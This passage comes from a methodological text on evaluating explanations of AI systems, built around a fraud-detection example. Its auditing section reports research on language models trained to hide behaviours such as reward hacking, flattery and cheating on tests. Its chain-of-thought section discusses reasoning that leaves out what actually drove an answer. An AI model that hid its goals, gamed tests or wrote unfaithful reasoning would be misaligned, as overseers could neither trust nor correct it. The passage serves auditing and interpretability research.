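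The arrow may also point the other way, as in the experiment by Silva and colleagues, where good scores may have raised trust. The hospital study would have a similar weakness, since staff would fill in the questionnaires only after using the system. In *That's a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models*, Rohrer, Hünermund and colleagues (2022) explain why researchers can't identify the right model by reversing arrows or comparing how well different models fit. They add that researchers can at least find where a model is wrong by testing whether variables that should be unrelated under the model are in fact unrelated.

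Changing the mediator itself would provide better evidence. Researchers could teach half the analysts in each condition how the fraud model works, making the study a factorial experiment with lists and lessons as factors. If the lessons raised understanding as much as the lists did but left accuracy unchanged, understanding would probably not be the reason the lists help. The lessons might also change analysts' confidence, though, so the test would not fully isolate the effect of understanding.

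*Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2020) points out that researchers can seldom manipulate a mediator directly, and that even randomising both the treatment and the mediator can't guarantee one of the usual assumptions. Here, that assumption relates how accurate an analyst would be with the list to how well she would understand the model without it, and nobody can observe the same analyst under both conditions at once.

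Path models are more dependable for ruling out a route. Because researchers assign the list at random, they can estimate its effect on understanding without these problems. If a precise experiment finds that the list doesn't change anyone's understanding, better understanding can't be the reason accuracy rose.

### A limit on what any explanation can add

All of these designs can waste participants' time if the task leaves no room for improvement. Researchers can check this in advance by calculating the theoretical value defined by Guo and colleagues. The calculation requires the possible states of the world (a payment is fraudulent or honest), the possible decisions (block or approve), a score for each decision in each state, and data on how often each state occurs with each combination of details. The perfect reasoner in their framework knows all of this but not whether the payment in question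 is fraudulent.

Suppose that only two details of a payment matter, and that every correct decision scores one point:

| Kind of payment (invented) | Payments | Frauds | Best decision | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account and distant delivery | 20 | 14 | Block | 14 |
| New account only | 20 | 4 | Approve | 16 |
| Distant delivery only | 20 | 2 | Approve | 18 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | Approve | 40 |
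| Total | 100 | 20 | | 88 |

Someone who sees no details does best by approving everything, which is right 80 times. The perfect reasoner is right 88 times, so the theoretical value is 88 − 80 = 8 payments. In general, if R(X) is the best average score with the details X, and R(∅) is the best average score without them, the value is:

Δ = R(X) − R(∅)

No list of reasons calculated from these details can raise the average above 88. Payments with the same details get the same list, so the list can't help anyone separate the 14 frauds in the first row from the 6 honest payments beside them. Guo and colleagues prove the general result with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information can't make it more useful to a perfect reasoner. The limit is the same for LIME, SHAP and any other method of this kind, so researchers can calculate it before they choose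 one.

They can also divide the value into what a perfect reasoner could learn from the explanation alone and what still requires the details. If the list showed only whether both warning signs were present, that would be enough to reach a score of 88. If it showed only whether the account was new, it would add nothing to the score, because only 18 of the 40 payments from new accounts are fraudulent and approving them would still be the better choice.

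That last result depends on counting every mistake equally. With a heavy penalty for missed fraud, the analyst should block all 40. The choice of score can also change the conclusion of a real experiment. In the 2022 fraud study, the analysts were less accurate than a rule of approving every payment. But under the study's cost assumptions, and if fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value, that rule would have lost about 13% of possible revenue, more than the analysts lost with or without genuine explanations.

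The limit also assumes that the researchers' data include everything the person knows. An analyst who phones the customer could exceed 88. Guo and colleagues suggest giving the perfect reasoner the person's decisions along with the model's data. If this improves the result, people know something that isn't in the data, and researchers should use the higher figure as the limit.

### Two experiments re-analysed

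Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In the first, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, so there was plenty of room for improvement. All three kinds of help that Guo and colleagues examined improved accuracy:

| What people saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
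|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted by LIME | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Words highlighted at random | +7 | 3 to 10 |

The random highlights contained no information about whether a review was fake, yet people did almost as well with them as with LIME's. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the content of LIME's highlights, perhaps from people reading more carefully. The calculated limit correctly indicated that people could improve, but a placebo condition was needed to show that little of the improvement might be due to LIME.

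In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues on beer and book reviews, the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points. In the re-analysis, almost none of them contained information that people's unaided decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues write that applying their method beforehand would have predicted that the explanations would be ineffective.

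The hotel reviews give a reason to doubt this, because people improved even with random highlights, which also added no information. An explanation that adds no information can therefore still help, unless people have no room to improve.

The method is more convincing as a way to plan an experiment. Guo and colleagues recommend a pilot study in which people make the decisions without explanations. For the fraud tool, this could reveal payments that analysts often misjudge even though the payment details point to the right answer. The company could then choose the explanations that contain most of the information that analysts fail to use, and test those in the full experiment.

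## Explanations and interpretability tools for language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the fraud tool, it could write a paragraph about each payment instead of the list of features that LIME or SHAP would produce. Researchers have also built interpretability tools that describe what happens inside the model. They can check whether the paragraph or description is accurate, or give it to someone doing a task and measure the results.

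### Scoring the description of a neuron

A neuron in a language model outputs a number, its activation, for each token the model reads. A high activation means that the neuron responds strongly to that token. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists three steps:

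1. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 uses the description to predict the neuron's activations.
3. The researchers score the description by comparing the predictions with the real activations.

This example uses an invented neuron with two competing descriptions. Correlation is one way to compare the columns, where 1 means a perfect match and about 0 means no relationship.

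| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "words about theft" | Predicted from "words about payments" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stolen | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| card | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| paid | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| for | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shoes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with the real activations | | 0.94 | −0.11 |

This is a simulatability test in which a language model replaces the person and predicts the activation of one neuron instead of the output of the model being explained. It needs no human participants, so the team could publish descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. In 2024, the non-profit research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

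According to OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 paper, GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions, and when the researchers changed the design of the model being described. A low score can therefore mean that the description is poor or that no short description fits the neuron. A high score shows only that the description predicts when the neuron is active, not how the neuron affects the model's output.

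### Description scores and practical tasks

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now describe the units of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many units, called latents, of which only a few are active at once. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the basic version calculates the latents h and then a reconstruction x̂:

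h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to keep the following sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises having many or large active latents. Researchers usually judge a new design by how well it reconstructs the activations with a given number of active latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether designs that do well on this measure are also more useful.

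One of their measures of reconstruction is the share of the model's performance that remains when x̂ replaces x. Suppose the model's average prediction error is 3.0 normally, 10.0 with the activations set to zero, and 3.7 with the reconstruction. The score is (3.7 − 10.0) ÷ (3.0 − 10.0) = 0.9, so the reconstruction preserves 90% of what the activations contribute.

They also scored descriptions, using a method from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). A language model describes a latent from examples, then predicts which passages in a new set activate it. The set mixes passages that activate the latent with random ones, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

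Other tests in the set of eight use the latents for a practical task. In one, a classifier meant to recognise people's professions has also learned to use their gender. Researchers switch off a few latents related to gender and measure how much better the classifier then recognises professions. In another, they try to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without damaging its other knowledge.

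Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, did best on five of the eight metrics, including the profession test. It was slightly worse than some others at reconstruction, so a team that chose by reconstruction alone would have rejected it.

As the researchers increased the number of latents in their autoencoders from about 4,000 to 65,000, description scores generally rose for every design, but most designs got worse at the profession test. This may be because larger autoencoders split one concept among many narrow latents. Each is easy to describe, but removing the whole concept requires finding them all.

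Description scores can also miss gaps in what a latent responds to. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent that responds to 95% of words starting with S and, for no apparent reason, fails to respond to the rest. The description "words starting with S" would probably score well, because few of the test passages would contain the exceptions, but an engineer who used the latent as a detector would miss one in 20 of these words.

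These findings may not apply to larger models. Matryoshka's advantage on the profession test did not appear in Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, perhaps because that model represents professions poorly. Simpler methods also beat the autoencoders on several tasks. The practical tests are closer to real use than a description score, but none involves anyone using the latents to investigate a model.

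### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

In an auditing experiment, researchers train a model to have an unwanted goal or habit and challenge others to find it. The experiment tests the whole system, meaning the model, the tools and the investigator together, on a task with a known answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams of people discovered the hidden objective, which was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers.

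Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that people can find a planted objective. But four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. Also, once a team knows the answer, it can't repeat the search with a different tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, a language model that chooses its own actions and uses software tools. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and the researchers had trained it not to confess. After each investigation the agent made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, which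 made 896 attempts per set.

In the control condition, the agent could only chat with the model. In the others it could also use one additional tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling, with inputs written by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion, with inputs written by a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with inputs written by a second model | 53.2% |
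| Prefilling, with inputs written by a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which alters activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the model continue plain text, prefilling makes it begin an answer with chosen words, and user sampling makes it write the user's side of a conversation. These techniques helped only when a second model produced many varied inputs for them.

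Tools that look inside the model helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on the versions easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest versions, which had learned from example conversations and had more effective training against confessing, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone. A developer who tested a tool only on the easy versions could badly overestimate how well it works.

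Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between a tool's results by itself and its value to the agent the "tool-to-agent gap", and offer three explanations:

- **The agent doesn't use the tool well.** In two-thirds of the investigations where text completion was available without a second model, the agent never tried it.
- **The tool distracts the agent.** After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. Half of these investigations used the questions to follow up Petri's ideas.
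- **The agent doesn't draw the right conclusion.** One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed latents for the format of programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

The last explanation also indicates why testing tools separately can mislead. While developing their tools, the researchers quickly checked whether the output was informative about the hidden behaviour. A judge who already knows the answer can recognise a clue much more easily than an investigator who has to work the answer out.

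However, a sparse autoencoder did help the agent with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in eight of 16 attempts with the autoencoder and in one of 16 with chat alone. A more capable agent might make better use of the same information, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. The experiment doesn't show how much the tools would help a human auditor. The researchers planted each behaviour through narrow training, which may make these behaviours easier to find than ones that arise by themselves.

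### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer may depend on something these steps leave out, even though they look like a direct record of how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithful reasoning as steps that correspond to the process the model used. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they look for behaviour that conflicts with the written steps.

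One test adds a hint to the prompt. For example, a model may advise blocking a payment but approve it when the prompt also mentions that a senior colleague thinks the payment is legitimate. If the written reasoning for the approval refers only to the customer's long history, it omits what changed the answer. Another test asks two questions that cannot both be answered yes, such as "Is payment A riskier than payment B?" and "Is payment B riskier than payment A?" If the model answers yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, it probably chose at least one answer before finding an argument for it.

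Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of models that reason before answering, describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. Cutting the reasoning short resembles a deletion test, with steps removed instead of features. If the answer stays the same without half the steps, the model may not have needed them. Inserting mistakes can give ambiguous results, because a model that ignores a mistake may have noticed and corrected it.

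Passing the hint test proves only that the model mentioned that hint. An earlier study reviewed in *Lie to Me* therefore distinguished faithfulness from monitorability. It found that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits important factors. In the fraud tool, for example, the model could write only true statements about the delivery address but never mention the customer's nationality.

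The results also depend on the models. One experiment that *Lie to Me* describes found reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested only QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, and used only hints about what the user believed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found reasoning models more faithful, but not completely so. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about the faithfulness of newer models.

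### How explanations change reliance

Most people who use a chatbot want to know whether its answer is right, not how the chatbot arrived at it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim (not the Kim of the 2024 review), Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied explanations that give reasons for believing an answer, whether or not they describe the model's process. In a first study, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions while thinking aloud, and nine took its explanations as more or less faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

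In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from an imaginary AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. They prepared the answers and explanations with GPT-4o in the summer of 2024.

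The first two columns of figures below are their results. The last two are calculated from these results, assuming that people would behave the same way if the AI were right more often.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall if the AI is right 50% of the time | Correct overall if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
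| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People agreed more with both right and wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. The increase for wrong answers, 4.6 percentage points, could be due to chance, but it did not differ significantly from the larger increase for right answers. People rated the explanations almost identically, at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Sources, in contrast, increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

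The best choice therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. Sources alone work better if it is right half the time, but adding an explanation helps if it is right more than about 57% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people would do even better by always agreeing with it.

The experiment had no condition without the AI, so it doesn't show whether Theta helped people overall. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, which is why people agreed with the bare answer more often when it was wrong. Fraud analysts, who know their subject, might be better at spotting a bad argument.

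Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap.

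The two population figures are useful to the reader even if they didn't influence the model's answer. A completely faithful account of bad reasoning could still persuade people. A faithfulness test therefore can't replace a test of reliance, and an auditor would learn little about what influenced the model from how often users agreed with it.

### When the explanation covers a whole run

An AI agent in the fraud department might look up a customer, check the delivery address, search past orders and then block a payment. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that what needs explaining here is the whole run. They write an ordinary prediction as y = f(x), with one input and one output, and a run as a sequence of states s, actions a and observations o:

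τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Suppose the agent confuses two customers at the second step and does everything else correctly. A list of the features behind the final decision might correctly include "new account", but the account belongs to the other customer. The analyst needs to see the second step to find the mistake.

Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-5 check the records of runs for six kinds of problem. In 50 airline customer-service tasks done by an agent using o4-mini, a model from April 2025, the clearest sign of failure was losing track of the situation, which GPT-5 found in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. The researchers also used SHAP to measure how strongly each kind of problem predicted failure across all the runs, but this couldn't show where a particular run went wrong.

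The evidence for that pattern is thin. The percentages correspond to ten of 19 failed runs and six of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. With the first set, a standard test gives p ≈ 0.03, which is weak for the largest of six comparisons. Even a reliable association wouldn't prove that losing track caused the failures, since harder tasks could cause both.

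Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, propose a test for explanations that name a particular step. They collected more than 1,300 agent runs and labelled the earlier step most responsible for the agent's action. In some of the unsafe runs, they also labelled any intermediate steps. An explanation method ranks the earlier steps, and researchers check whether it puts the labelled one first. One of their baseline methods removes each step in turn, which can produce unnatural runs if later steps refer to the missing one. The labels came from a language model and human reviewers, so a good score shows that a method agrees with their judgement of the cause, which may be wrong.

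A summary in ordinary language has to be accurate about many steps. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of writing such summaries on 548 runs in which agents answered questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the summaries and also powered the agents in 432 of the runs. In the simpler method, the model summarised the record of a run directly. In the other, software first broke the user's request into requirements, then checked at every step whether the agent acted as if a requirement had been met and whether the record contained evidence for this. If the fraud agent treated an account as two years old when no search had returned its age, the software would label that requirement "ungrounded".

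People compared some of the summaries with the original records. They were satisfied with 97% of those based on the step-by-step analysis but with only 31% of the direct ones. They judged 73% of the direct summaries reasonably complete but rejected 46% as unfaithful to the record. A supervisor reading only the summary could not easily tell that it was unfaithful. The comparison covered only 12 questions, and the direct method produced no summary for 18% of the full set of runs, mostly long ones.

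Using a language model as the judge would have hidden much of this difference. People and the judge, a version of Meta's Muse Spark, both rated 23 of the direct summaries. People rated 22% of them satisfactory, and the judge rated 83% satisfactory. The judge was more useful when it compared summaries with the step-by-step analysis, where it flagged 14 of the 16 summaries that people considered unfaithful.

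These ratings evaluate the summaries, which can describe only what the agent's software recorded. The ratings don't show whether the summaries would help a supervisor catch more mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving fraud supervisors the same runs with the record alone, the record and a direct summary, or the record and a step-by-step summary, then measuring how many faulty decisions they reverse and how long they take. Some runs should contain no mistakes, because otherwise a summary that made supervisors suspicious of everything would look like a success.

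## Choosing a level and reporting it

Researchers should write down the claim they want to make before they choose a method, because the claim determines most of the study's design. This applies whether they are testing a list of features or a summary of an agent's run.

### From a claim to a design

"The fraud tool is explainable" is too vague to test, because it could be about the list of reasons, the analyst's understanding or her decisions. Researchers can turn a claim into a design by answering five questions:

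- **Level:** If the claim is false, does the fault lie in the list, in the analyst's trust or understanding, or in the work she and the tool do together?
- **Comparison:** What would the analyst or the software have instead of the thing the claim is about?
- **Participants:** Is the claim about people, and if so, which people?
- **Task:** What do they have to do before the claim can turn out to be wrong?
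- **Main outcome:** Which number would change the researchers' minds, and how large a difference would matter?

Here are the answers for three claims about the fraud tool:

| | "The list is faithful" | "Analysts trust it appropriately" | "It reduces losses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | The explanation | One concept, appropriate reliance | The whole system |
| Comparison | Random features, and a list from another method | The same advice without the list, and with a placebo list | The same tool without the list |
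| Participants | None | Fraud analysts | The company's own analysts |
| Task | None: software alters past payments | Judge a payment, see the advice, judge again | Review payments as in normal work |
| Main outcome | Fall in the fraud score | Errors corrected and right answers kept | Money lost through wrong decisions |
| What a good result leaves open | Whether analysts can use the list | Whether the company saves money | Whether the list describes the model correctly |

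### "The list is faithful"

Researchers first have to say what the list is for, because the choice of fidelity metric depends on its purpose. If analysts use the list to choose which facts to check, a suitable test is to compare the effect of deleting the listed features with the effect of deleting random ones.

They also have to choose which payments to test. To support a claim about a list for analysts, they need a sample from the analysts' queue. At the company in the two fraud experiments, the model decided about 85% of payments automatically, and analysts mostly saw the rest. Suppose the list beats a random one on 95% of the automatic cases but on only 55% of the cases that reach an analyst. Across all payments, it beats the random list 89% of the time. But nobody reads the list for the automatic cases, and on the others it does barely better than the roughly 50% expected by chance.

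### "Analysts trust it appropriately"

Researchers have to state what analysts trust and whether "trust" means an attitude or a behaviour. If they mean the attitude, they have to vary the accuracy of the advice and check whether trust rises and falls with it. To show that the list improves this match, they also need to compare groups with and without the list. This effect is an interaction between the list and the accuracy of the advice, which may take many more participants to detect.

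The table uses the behavioural meaning, with RAIR and RSR as the outcomes. RSR, the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice, takes many payments to measure. In the invented example, only 10 of every 100 payments combine a right first answer with wrong advice. To estimate an RSR of 60% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 90 such cases in each condition, which means about 900 payments. With that many, they could easily detect a fall from 60% to 20%, but not one from 60% to 55%.

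Researchers could get more of these cases by choosing payments the model gets wrong, but analysts might then learn to distrust a tool that deserves more trust in normal use.

### "It reduces losses"

The word "it" needs a definition here. The comparison in the table suits a company that already has the tool and is deciding whether to switch on the lists. A company deciding whether to buy the tool should compare working with the tool to working without it.

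The outcome has to include the cost of blocking honest customers, or analysts could seem to save money by blocking everyone. But in live work, the company may never learn whether a payment it blocked was honest. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), a report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, describes the same gap in lending, where nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers could instead use old payments with known outcomes, though this would be less realistic. They could also let through a small random sample of payments that would otherwise be blocked, and accept the losses.

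### What studies measure in practice

Many researchers name one quality as their aim and then measure another. *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) covers 71 experiments from 67 papers, all about interactive systems that let users influence a model or its output. Seven experiments measured trust in the model, four measured trust in the explanation, and none measured fidelity. Another 12 papers named trust in the model as an aim without measuring it, and 21 did the same with the model's interpretability.

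Two of the systems were for detecting fraud. One team had worked with a bank and named trust among the main concerns of financial institutions. They then evaluated how their system compared with programs such as Excel, what insights users gained and what could be improved. In the other study, experts reported more confidence in their conclusions when they used the system, but Sperrle and colleagues note that the paper doesn't explain what the comparison was.

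Sperrle and colleagues left out papers that evaluated only the algorithm, and researchers usually test fidelity without users. The absence of fidelity tests among the papers they reviewed is therefore weak evidence of how often the field as a whole tests fidelity. Still, participants in these experiments were judging explanations whose accuracy the experiments did not check. In one experiment, participants were eager to find reasons why an explanation made sense before they asked whether it was correct.

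The opposite gap, explanations that nobody tests with people, seems to be larger. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database of research papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these, set aside 16 that were off topic, and found that 128 had tested an explanation with people, or 0.7% of all 18,254.

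The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for "human", "user" or "end-user" directly before words such as "test", "trial" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 40 doctors" would have counted as having no human testing. Nauta and colleagues found a share of 22% among the papers on new methods that they read. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise their figure to only 7%, but the error could be larger.

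The findings on the 237 relevant papers don't depend on the count of the other 18,000. Even among these papers, which used the terms, 109 (46%) had no human evaluation. Some authors said their method was explainable by design, and others only compared its output with labels that people had written earlier. The evaluations in the other 128 papers were often weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many researchers asked participants little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or compared the new explanation with an obviously bad one, such as one with grammatical errors.

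Suh and colleagues call human testing the gold standard for claims of explainability and compare it to clinical trials of a drug. The comparison works for claims about what people understand or do, but not for claims that an explanation is faithful to the model. Suh and colleagues make an exception for some scientific work, in which experts can check directly whether an explanation has revealed a real principle. A paper with no human participants is therefore not necessarily deficient, as long as its authors claim only what they tested.

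### Which qualities matter for which use

An analyst, an engineer and an auditor can use the same list but need different things from it. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts on explainable AI to rate the importance of 12 qualities of an explanation for six uses, such as supporting a decision or auditing a model. On a five-point scale, the experts rated completeness 4.37 for auditing but 3.11 for decision support, where it ranked last. They rated faithfulness above 4 for every use. A survey of 32 people with investing experience produced a broadly similar pattern.

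These ratings are only opinions about what would help. For instance, both groups put compactness near the bottom for decision support, but this doesn't show that an analyst with one minute per payment would do well with a long list.

The Dagstuhl seminar built on this work and added qualities that the 12 had left out, including trust, reliance and team performance. Stumpf and colleagues match measures to uses, which for the fraud tool would mean the following:

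- **Improving the model.** An engineer or analyst corrects the model's mistakes with and without explanations, and researchers compare how much better the model becomes. A before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because corrections would probably improve the model anyway.
- **Auditing the model.** An auditor needs to understand the model, so researchers test her understanding and the explanations' fidelity, stability and coverage of different cases. Stumpf and colleagues consider team performance and reliance irrelevant here. They do include the auditor's own trust, which seems a weak measure, since she could trust a flawed model.
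- **Supporting decisions.** Researchers measure the quality of the decisions and whether people follow the right advice.

In one study design for decision support, a nurse must choose which patient gets the only free bed in intensive care. She first chooses from ten patients without the AI's help, then sees its ranking by urgency and chooses again. One group of nurses sees only the ranking. A second group also sees what would have to change for another patient to rank higher, and a third sees how much each piece of information contributed to ranking one patient above another. The designers set the AI to be right 80% of the time because they feared that a lower rate would turn nurses against it.

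With three groups, this plan covers all four conditions of a full comparison, because the nurses' first choices show how they do alone and the researchers know the AI's accuracy. The main outcomes are whether the nurse picks the right patient and, if not, how far down the correct ranking her choice is. Researchers would report results separately for right and wrong AI advice. Afterwards, the nurses could take an optional test of understanding, in which they predict how the AI ranks new patients, and fill in questionnaires on trust and satisfaction.

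Stumpf and colleagues count every case in which the AI is wrong and the final choice matches its advice as overreliance, including cases where the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. In the invented fraud data, the analyst ends up agreeing with 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations without the list and 18 with it, but on 10 of those 20 payments her first answer was already the same wrong one. The advice therefore misled her 4 times without the list and 8 times with it. That is twice as many, while the count under the broader definition rose by less than a third. Researchers who collect first answers should use them to separate mistakes caused by the advice from those people had already made.

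The plan also has no test of fidelity, although elsewhere in the report Stumpf and colleagues want researchers to check that an explanation is technically sound before showing it to users.

### Reporting what a study did

Even a well-designed study is hard to use if readers can't tell what the researchers tested. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a one-page card on which researchers state what they are evaluating, how, with whom, over what period, and how they checked the evaluation itself. Under "how", they say whether the evaluation is intrinsic (assessing the system's internal capabilities) or extrinsic (assessing its performance in real-world scenarios). A deletion test would be intrinsic, and measuring how much money analysts lost would be extrinsic.

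Ma and colleagues used the card to review 39 systems built on language models. Of the 21 papers from conferences on human-computer interaction, 20 had an extrinsic evaluation, compared with 10 of the 18 from conferences on language processing. But "extrinsic" is used loosely here, since only two of the 39 teams put their system into everyday use, and eight of the 25 papers with numerical extrinsic results reported only users' ratings.

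The card has two weaknesses for explainable AI. Researchers can say that they evaluated the model or the system, but there is no separate option for the explanation. There is also no line for the comparison condition, although Ma and colleagues mention one in their own example. An invented card for the reliance experiment could add the missing information:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is being evaluated? | Whether the list of reasons helps analysts follow right advice and reject wrong advice |
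| How? | Extrinsic: analysts judge past payments before and after seeing the advice |
| Who takes part? | 12 fraud analysts, who are both experts and intended users |
| When? | Short-term: two three-hour sessions, with 75 payments per analyst in each condition |
| How did the researchers check the evaluation? | They counterbalanced the conditions and tested the instructions on two other analysts |
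| Compared with what? (added) | The same advice without a list, and with a placebo list |
| What did they not evaluate? (added) | Fidelity, money lost, and changes in reliance over several weeks |

The last line follows advice from Sperrle and colleagues, who ask researchers to state which aspects they did not evaluate. Listing "trust" there would have helped readers of the bank study. Sperrle and colleagues also provide a checklist for planning a study and a longer form for reporting one, and ask researchers to define words such as "trustworthiness", whose meaning varies between papers.

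There is little evidence that such forms help. Ma and colleagues asked two doctoral students to plan how they would repeat another team's evaluation. One overlooked two of its three parts until seeing the card. But both students were revising plans they had already written, so a second look at the paper might also have helped. Ma and colleagues also worry that researchers will fill in cards for show. A card with "fraud analysts" in one box and "reduces losses" in the claim would still be misleading if the analysts had only filled in a questionnaire.

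### Several small studies instead of one large one

No single experiment can properly test all three claims about the fraud tool. Sperrle and colleagues recommend several smaller, focused studies, and ask reviewers not to expect one paper to evaluate every part of a complex system. Their example is three papers on software that sorts documents by topic. Each covered a version for a different group of users, from subject experts to machine-learning specialists, but the studies had comparable designs. Participants improved the software's topics, and other people then rated the original and improved topics without knowing which was which.

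For the fraud tool, the company could start with the fidelity test, then run the reliance experiment, and measure losses only if the list passes both. But a list that fails to improve reliance might still save money by making analysts faster, so the company should skip measuring losses after a failed reliance experiment only if it doesn't care about speed.

The results can be combined only if the studies have enough in common. Suppose one team tests the fidelity of LIME's lists on all payments, another tests reliance with students and shortened lists, and a third measures losses after an update to the model. Each study could be sound, but together they wouldn't show that a faithful list improved reliance and thereby reduced losses. The teams would need to use the same version of the model, the same lists and payments from the same queue, or show that the differences don't matter.

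### Standard designs and designs for one use

If every team invents its own test, nobody can compare the results. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith reported that 160 publications had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI, and Nava Tintarev said that researchers had repeated few studies. A standard design would let a company compare two explanation methods from different papers, and would make it harder for researchers to pick whichever measure made their method look good.

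But a standard test can be wrong for a particular purpose. For example, Liao and colleagues point out that asking people to predict a model's output doesn't show whether an explanation helps them recognize when a prediction is uncertain. For decision support, they suggest testing this directly by asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain.

Their survey offers some support for a compromise in which researchers share one design for all decision support and another for all auditing. The experts' ratings depended on what people would use the explanation for, but did not differ significantly between five applications, including loans, hiring and medical diagnosis. With only about seven experts per application, though, the survey could easily have missed real differences.

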